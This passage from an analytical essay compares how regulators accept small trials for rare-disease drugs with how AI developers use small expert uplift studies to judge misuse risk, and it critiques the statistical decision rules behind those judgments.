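The FDA refused approval in May 2025 but suggested that Stealth apply for accelerated approval based on knee strength. It granted accelerated approval in September for patients who weigh at least 30 kilograms, on condition that the company confirm the benefit in a further trial. Knee strength is closer to what patients care about than a protein level in a biopsy, but it was a secondary outcome that became the basis for approval only after both primary outcomes had failed. The EMA's willingness to consider all sensible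 outcomes together carries the same risk that an outcome will be chosen after the results are known.

Elamipretide would not qualify for the Rare Disease Evidence Principles, because it neither corrects the gene nor replaces a missing protein, so the link from drug to benefit is less direct than for uridine triacetate or cerliponase alfa. The EMA considers results more credible when researchers can trace each step from exposure to the drug, through its effect on the body, to an improvement in patients. For eteplirsen, researchers could trace the first steps, but the measured effect was tiny.

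### When external controls were not enough

Biohaven tested its drug troriluzole in a randomized trial of more than 200 patients with spinocerebellar ataxia, a disease that gradually destroys coordination. The trial missed its primary outcome at 48 weeks. The company then compared patients who had taken the drug for three years with untreated patients from natural-history studies, and reported that the disease had progressed 50% to 70% more slowly in the treated patients.

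The FDA refused the troriluzole application in November 2025. According to Biohaven, it cited potential bias, design flaws, a lack of pre-specification and unmeasured differences between the groups. Troriluzole was tested in far more patients than cerliponase alfa, but a larger sample does not remove bias. The disease progresses slowly and unevenly, so modest differences between treated and untreated patients could produce an apparent benefit. The randomized comparison had also not clearly supported the drug.

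BioSpace's *Rare Disease Experts See Futility in FDA's Proposed Framework* (2025) lists several other refusals that year, including one for Capricor, which was developing a cell therapy for the heart damage in Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Capricor's application relied on a randomized trial with 20 patients and a comparison of patients in its open-label extension with untreated patients. The FDA found that this fell short of substantial evidence and asked for more data. In December 2025, the company reported that a randomized trial with 106 patients had met its primary outcome. The therapy may well have worked all along, but the earlier data were not enough to show it. The refusal delayed access for patients, but it also preserved the reason to wait for much better evidence.

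The decisions differ in how much work the comparison had to do:

| Drug | Main evidence | Course without treatment | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uridine triacetate | 4 patients, plus older case reports | Well known, returns when treatment stops | Full approval |
| Cerliponase alfa | 22 children and 42 external controls | Rapid, predictable decline | Full approval |
| Eteplirsen | 12 boys, plus biopsies | Decline at varying speed | Accelerated approval in the US, refusal in the EU |
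| Elamipretide | Crossover with 12 patients | Variable | Refusal, then accelerated approval |
| Troriluzole | Over 200 patients, then external controls | Slow, variable decline | Refusal |

In the two full approvals, the drug replaced something the body lacks, and doctors could predict the course of the disease. The two drugs given accelerated approval had plausible mechanisms but less clear effects, and the FDA relied on a follow-up trial in each case to determine whether the drug worked.

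### How common such approvals are, and what happens afterwards

Regulators rarely approve a drug on four or twelve patients, but they often accept less than the conventional evidence. Frank Sasinowski, a lawyer who has advised drug companies, examined 135 orphan drugs for conditions other than cancer in *Quantum of Effectiveness Evidence in FDA's Approval of Orphan Drugs* (2012). The FDA had approved 45 of them on conventional evidence and had shown some flexibility for the other 90. His classification required judgement, but the difference is large enough to leave little doubt that flexibility was routine long before the recent guidance.

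Approval on a single trial is also common outside rare diseases. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Downing et al., 2014) found that the FDA relied on one main trial for 37% of the uses it approved for new drugs between 2005 and 2012.

The clearest comparison of size and design concerns cancer. Kesselheim, Myers and Avorn (2011) studied 27 new cancer drugs in *Characteristics of Clinical Trials to Support Approval of Orphan vs Nonorphan Drugs for Cancer*:

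| Main trials of new cancer drugs, 2004–2010 | Orphan | Other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median number of participants | 96 | 290 |
| Randomized | 30% | 80% |

A quarter of the orphan trials had 66 participants or fewer. These figures probably overstate how often orphan trials in general lack randomization, because tumours rarely shrink by themselves, which lets cancer researchers learn more from a single-arm trial.

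Confirmatory trials after accelerated approval are sometimes late, and they do not always show a benefit. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department, reviewed accelerated approvals for all diseases. Of 278 approvals, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had passed their original deadline, and many of the others were recent. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Ian Liu and colleagues, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 43% of them.

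### Has flexibility let weak drugs through?

Critics can point to approved drugs that later failed. In 2022, the FDA approved Relyvrio for the nerve disease ALS, based largely on one trial with 137 participants. A later trial with 664 participants found no benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2024. By then, patients had spent time and money on a treatment that probably didn't help them.

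Small trials provide even less evidence about safety. If none of 12 patients has a fatal side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 22%, at the one-sided 95% level. In June 2025, the FDA gave the viral vector used in Sarepta's gene therapies a special designation meant to ease the development of further treatments. It revoked the designation weeks later after three deaths linked to the technology, BioSpace reports.

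Doctors for America (2026), an association of physicians, accepts unusual trial designs for rare diseases but wants to keep the standard of proof. It argued in October that "flexibility in whether a drug must be shown to work" is not appropriate. It asked the FDA to explain publicly any departure from earlier agreements with companies, and to consult independent advisers whenever substantial uncertainty remains.

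Patients and regulators answer that refusing a drug can also do harm. About 30 million Americans have a rare disease, and only about 5% of recognized rare diseases had an approved treatment in 2025, according to MichBio. A larger trial in five years would not help a child who is losing the ability to walk now. When the FDA (2026) launched its Rare Disease Framework Initiative in October, it promised to consider what evidence is realistically obtainable in each disease while maintaining rigorous standards. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, cited by MichBio, think the main problem is inconsistency, because companies cannot tell in advance how much flexibility they will get. RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence* reports that some commenters on a related FDA proposal went further and asked the agency to reconsider its focus on randomized trials.

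Both errors have a price, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how they trade off. Suppose companies test 100 drugs for rare diseases, of which 20 work, and the trials are too small to have more than 40% power under the usual standard:

| One-sided false-positive rate | Power | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 40% | 8 | 2 | 12 |
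| 15% | 75% | 15 | 12 | 5 |

The looser standard gets seven more working drugs to patients, along with ten more useless ones, and doctors can no longer assume that an approved drug probably works. Which standard is better depends on how much harm the useless drugs do and how soon someone identifies them. The looser standard may be better for a disease that is quickly fatal and has no other treatment, if the follow-up trials take place.

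That condition is the weak point in the regulators' case. Once a drug is on the market, few patients want to risk receiving a placebo, and the company has little reason to hurry. Congress responded in 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Even that may not be enough for a disease with 150 patients, because the second trial would have to recruit largely the same people as the first.

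## When is a small study enough to base a decision on?

A study with a few dozen experts can be enough to justify safeguards on an AI model, because safeguards can make sense even when the model is probably harmless. The same study is rarely enough to show that the model is safe. How much evidence a decision needs depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, which standard significance levels don't account for.

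### Weighing the costs of error

A developer deciding on safeguards can make two mistakes. It can release a dangerous model without them, or restrict a harmless model for no reason. If p is the probability that the model gives dangerous uplift, safeguards are the better choice when

p > cost of needless safeguards / (cost of needless safeguards + cost of missing dangerous uplift)

If missing dangerous uplift is nine times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), so the developer should add safeguards once the probability of danger exceeds 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives the same kind of formula for doctors choosing between monitoring a patient and starting aggressive treatment. The harm from a miss should include only what the safeguards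 would have prevented, so weak safeguards raise the threshold.

This can depart far from significance testing, as an example with invented costs shows. Needless safeguards cost $10 million, and missing a dangerous model costs $90 million. Before its trial, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model gives a dangerous uplift of 1 SD and an 80% chance that it gives none. The trial has 12 experts with AI and 6 without, like Anthropic's virology trial, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.5 SD.

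| Policy | Estimated uplift that triggers safeguards | Harmless models restricted | Dangerous models missed | Average cost per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act if the probability of danger exceeds 10% | 0.30 SD | 28% | 8% | $3.6 million |
| Act if uplift is significant at the 5% level | 0.98 SD | 2.5% | 48% | $8.9 million |
| Act if uplift is significant at the 0.5% level | 1.40 SD | 0.25% | 79% | $14.2 million |
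| Always act, without a trial | None needed | 100% | 0% | $8.0 million |

A developer that waited for significance at the 5% level would do worse than one that skipped the trial and restricted every model. The probability of danger starts above the threshold for restriction, and only an estimate below 0.30 SD would lower it enough to justify leaving the model unrestricted. This cutoff depends on the prior. If the developer had started with a 5% chance of danger, it would need an estimate of at least 0.69 SD to justify restricting the model, which is still well short of significance.

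### Reasons for a stricter standard

By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims. The field is young, so an early false positive can set a precedent for later work. Researchers can also analyse the same data in many ways, and companies and governments may base major deployment decisions on the results. The guidelines allow a looser level for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per arm. When the likely effect size is unknown, they suggest planning for 0.3 to 0.4 SD. Detecting an effect of that size at the 0.5% level takes roughly 170 to 300 people per arm, more than many specialties could supply.

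Manski objects to any fixed significance level. He argues that the theory of hypothesis testing gives no reason to accept a 5% risk of a false positive and a 10% to 20% risk of a false negative, and that it leaves out how much harm each error does. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the level that would minimize the expected harm to patients from drug trials. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, it was 27.9%, compared with the usual one-sided 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, so weighing harms can also make the standard stricter. Regulators have mostly not followed this approach. *Bayesian Approaches for Confirmatory Trials in Rare Diseases* notes that they do not generally support raising the false-positive rate when patients are few.

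The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a scientific claim and a safety decision need different standards of evidence. The AI guidelines themselves treat p-values as a continuous scale and recommend labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" over "significant" and "not significant". A developer can call its evidence of uplift suggestive and still add safeguards.

The better argument for a fixed level is that it is harder to manipulate. Under the cost-based approach, a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose a low cost for a miss and a low prior probability of danger. An agency that uses this approach should therefore fix the costs and the prior before it sees the results, and publish the range of values that would lead to the same decision.

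### What is one more expert worth?

The same calculation gives a value for each additional participant. With the costs and prior from the example, and experts split evenly between two arms, the average cost falls as follows:

| Experts in total | Average cost per model | Saved by each expert added since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $8.0 million | |
| 8 | $5.4 million | $330,000 |
| 16 | $3.6 million | $220,000 |
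| 24 | $2.6 million | $140,000 |
| 40 | $1.3 million | $77,000 |
| 80 | $0.3 million | $26,000 |

A virologist who works 16 hours at $300 an hour costs about $5,000. Under these assumptions, the developer should keep recruiting well past 40 experts, and it will probably run out of virologists to recruit before hiring another stops being worth the cost.

Real uplift can take any value, not just 0 or 1 SD, and the benefit of extra participants then fades more slowly. Wrong decisions happen mostly when the two options are almost equally good. As the number of participants n grows, this zone of confusion shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the typical loss from a wrong choice within it. The expected loss per person affected therefore falls in proportion to 1/n. If the decision affects N people and each participant costs c, then for some constant a,

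total expected loss ≈ a × N/n + c × n

This is smallest at n = √(a × N/c), so the best sample size grows with the square root of the population affected. Stallard, Miller and colleagues prove this for a broad class of drug trials in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (2016). According to *Recent advances in methodology for clinical trials in small populations* (2018), the constant depends on the prior and on how the analyst values the outcomes.

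In one of Stallard and colleagues' examples, a trial compares a new treatment with an old one that works half the time. If only 100 people will ever have the disease, the best trial has nine patients. If 10,000 people had it, the square-root rule would give a trial of about 100. In another example, with 5,000 patients and different costs, the formula gives a trial of 102 participants and a decision rule with a false-positive rate of 39%.

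In *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, Pearce, Hee and colleagues (2018) reach a similar result for two ways of treating haemophilia A, a bleeding disorder. For a population of about 4,000 patients over 20 years, the best trial has 46 participants and a one-sided significance level of 36%. They value it at $141 million, and a conventional trial of 268 participants at $109 million. The significance level is this lenient partly because they already expected the new treatment to be worth its cost. They also find that larger populations justify requiring stronger evidence if the treatment is costly or harmful.

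This work sometimes supports running a small uplift study. If a specialty has 200 members and the question is whether an AI tool helps them work, the decision affects about 200 people, and a small trial is appropriate. But a decision about misuse can affect millions of people outside the specialty. The square-root rule then calls for a much larger study, even though the same shortage of experts makes one difficult to run.

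How long the decision lasts also matters. Stallard and colleagues allow for the chance that a better treatment will make a trial's result obsolete. If developers replace models four times as often, each decision affects a quarter as many people and the best sample size is half as large.

Small studies are easiest to defend as a basis for a decision when a mistake in either direction would do about the same harm. A laboratory choosing between two AI tools for its virologists can pick the one with the higher average score, as Manski recommends for comparing treatments. He judges such rules by their regret, the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss. With ten experts per tool, the regret is never more than about 0.08 standard deviations (SD), although the trial would reliably detect only differences of 1.25 SD or more. The regret stays low because a wrong choice is unlikely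 when the tools differ greatly and does little harm when they differ slightly. By a related calculation, Manski and a colleague found that 488 patients would have been enough for a near-optimal choice in a melanoma trial that had 1,939.

### Why "no significant uplift" does not show safety

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors in China tested lopinavir–ritonavir on patients with severe disease. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.7 points more. The doctors concluded that "no benefit was observed", and US treatment guidelines called the findings negative because the difference was not statistically significant. Manski disagrees, arguing that the data were suggestive evidence of a benefit. The much larger British trial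 RECOVERY later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, but the first trial was too small to establish that.

A claim of safety requires the upper confidence bound on uplift to lie below the equivalence margin. With arms of 12 and 6 participants, the one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 × 0.5 ≈ 0.8 SD above the estimate. If the margin is 0.5 SD, experts with AI would therefore have to score at least 0.3 SD worse than those without it. A model that gives no uplift would pass this test only 26% of the time.

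The number of experts needed for a useful test depends heavily on the margin. The following figures assume that true uplift is zero and that the study should confirm safety 80% of the time:

| Equivalence margin | Experts in parallel groups | Experts in a crossover, ρ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 SD | 275 | 55 |
| 0.5 SD | 99 | 20 |
| 0.8 SD | 39 | 8 |

The smallest crossover would need about two more people because the SD is unknown. Positive carryover would also make the model look safer than it is. If the model's true uplift is a harmless 0.2 SD, showing that it is below 0.5 SD takes the number of people listed in the 0.3 SD row.

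A wide margin would make the test easier to pass. With a margin of 1 SD, a model that provides no uplift would pass the trial with arms of 12 and 6 about 64% of the time. But an uplift just under 1 SD would let the average expert with AI outscore more than 80% of unaided experts, which is hard to call unimportant. The developer should set the margin before the trial, based on an estimate of how much harm a given uplift would cause.

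### How developers' decision rules perform

Outsiders can judge a decision rule only if they can tell what would trigger it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, could not tell what would trigger one of Anthropic's rules for Claude Opus 4. The rule used a threshold of five times the performance of people with only the internet. Those people averaged 25%, so the threshold was 125% on a scale that ends at 100%.

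Anthropic published clearer rules for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In its trial of ten catastrophe plans, one credible, highly uplifted plan would be enough for the result to count as notable. If each biologist has a 10% chance of producing such a plan, the probability of a notable result is 65%. It is 40% if each has a 5% chance, and 89% if each has a 20% chance. The rule is sensitive for so few people, which suits a case where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

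Even so, zero successes is only mildly reassuring. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% probability that its model is dangerous, meaning that 10% of biologists would succeed with it. Ten failures lower the probability to 8%, just under the 10% threshold for action. If the developer had started at 25%, the probability would still be slightly above the threshold. The trial also had no group without AI, so graders had to judge how much the model had helped.

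Anthropic's rule also requires the results to be distinguishable from those of earlier models, which could remove most of its sensitivity. Anthropic names no statistical test for this. If the rule required a significant difference from ten people who used an older model, none of whom produced a qualifying plan, at least five of the ten new plans would have to qualify. If each person has a 10% chance of producing a qualifying plan, that happens about 0.2% of the time. A safer rule would treat one qualifying plan as an alarm and use the comparison with older models only to interpret it.

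Anthropic's red-team exercise used a different rule. More than a dozen experts questioned the model and graded its help from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic based the rule on these grades rather than on how feasible the plans were, because experts can already find credible routes to catastrophic harm without the model.

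A median grade of 2 or more suggests that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons, and the median was exactly 2. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model crossed this threshold, but applied strong safeguards anyway. This was a sensible use of a small panel because the decision did not depend on proving uplift.

The rule for the more serious danger, help with creating new weapons, requires a grade of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. Nobody gave that grade. But with 15 experts, the rule requires five such grades, and if one in five experts like these would give a 4, it would be met only 16% of the time. Requiring several votes protects against one overenthusiastic grader, but it works badly if the model helps with a step that only one or two panel members understand, because the others cannot recognise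 the help. Asking a second specialist to check every 4 would reduce false alarms without ignoring a warning from only one expert.

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. They agreed that it probably could not replace the specialised expertise needed for a new weapon, but criticised Anthropic for relying on so few people. Some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. If all three experts in a sample see no serious danger, the one-sided 95% confidence bound still allows up to 63% of such experts to disagree. The reviewers asked Anthropic to recruit more experts and let third parties check its conclusions.

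A larger study can still have a decision rule that is poorly suited to showing safety. Gupta and colleagues, who had 527 usable participants, counted uplift as material only if the difference on at least one metric was significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the metric's range. Both conditions had to hold in two comparisons, one between people who planned with AI and people who planned without it, and one between plans written without AI and the same plans after their writers revised them with AI. In the second comparison, the AI revision always comes second, so any benefit from an extra day's work counts as uplift.

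Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then added adversarial examples to the model's training, updated its content filter and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The rule thus led to a concrete safety improvement, which many uplift studies have not done. It also protects well against false alarms, because the same metric has to pass several tests.

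Correcting for multiple tests raises the risk of missing real uplift. In the biological domain, 49 people planned with AI and 90 without it, enough to detect an effect of about 0.5 SD in a single test. Plans in that domain had five graded steps and 29 metrics, and if the correction covered them all, the minimum detectable effect on any one metric would be about 0.7 SD. Failing to exceed the threshold is therefore weak evidence of safety. Amazon could support a better claim by reporting the one-sided upper confidence bound on uplift for each metric and comparing it with a margin. With groups of this size, that bound lies only about 0.3 SD above the estimate. The claim would still apply only to novices.

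### Does the precedent of orphan drugs carry over?

The FDA has approved drugs for rare diseases on very small trials, but a developer cannot simply cite those approvals in support of a small safety study. The two cases put the burden of proof in different places:

| | Drug for a rare disease | AI model that its developer calls safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the applicant has to show | The drug has an effect | Any uplift is small |
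| Likely outcome of a very weak study | No approval | "No significant uplift" |
| Who decides | A regulator that can refuse | Often the developer itself |
| Who bears the harm of a wrong decision | Mainly patients who take the drug | Possibly people who never used the model |
| Correction after a mistake | Withdrawal of the drug | New safeguards or withdrawal, unless the weights are public |

Fewer participants, noisier grading and a shorter time limit all make a significant result less likely. That hurts a drug company trying to show that its drug works, but it helps an AI developer that wants to report no uplift. Requiring the upper confidence bound on uplift to be below a set margin removes this advantage, because a weak study then fails.

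The drug-trial precedent also depends on effect size. The most convincing small drug trials found very large effects in diseases with a predictable course. The same reasoning works for an uplift study that finds danger. If unaided experts succeed at a task only 1% of the time, three successes among ten experts with AI would happen in about one in 9,000 such studies if AI made no difference. But a safety claim is about an effect near zero, so there is no large effect to make up for a small sample. The precedent therefore supports acting on a small study that finds large uplift, but it doesn't support trusting one that finds none.

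Independence also matters more when a weak study benefits the company that runs it. Drug companies run their own trials too, but a regulator reviews the evidence. Amazon and Anthropic both tested their own models and set their own thresholds. Ho and Berg argue that developers have an incentive to under-report biological risks or test for them too little, and that third-party evaluations may deserve more trust. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists uplift studies as one possible method for testing the most capable models. It asks developers that sign it to evaluate these models with scientific rigour and, with some exceptions, to involve independent external evaluators. It sets no minimum number of participants, so an assessor still has to judge whether a study of 12 or 18 experts supports the claim.

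Follow-up could partly compensate for weak evidence, as it is meant to after accelerated approval of a drug. A developer could first release a model to vetted users, keep recruiting experts, and widen access only if the upper bound falls below the margin. As with drugs, recruiting a comparison group would be harder once people have the product. Uplift studies also have less time than drug trials. If a follow-up takes a year and the developer replaces the model after six months, the result will arrive too late to check the release decision. The restrictions should therefore stay in place by default until the evidence arrives, so that a delay burdens the developer rather than the public.
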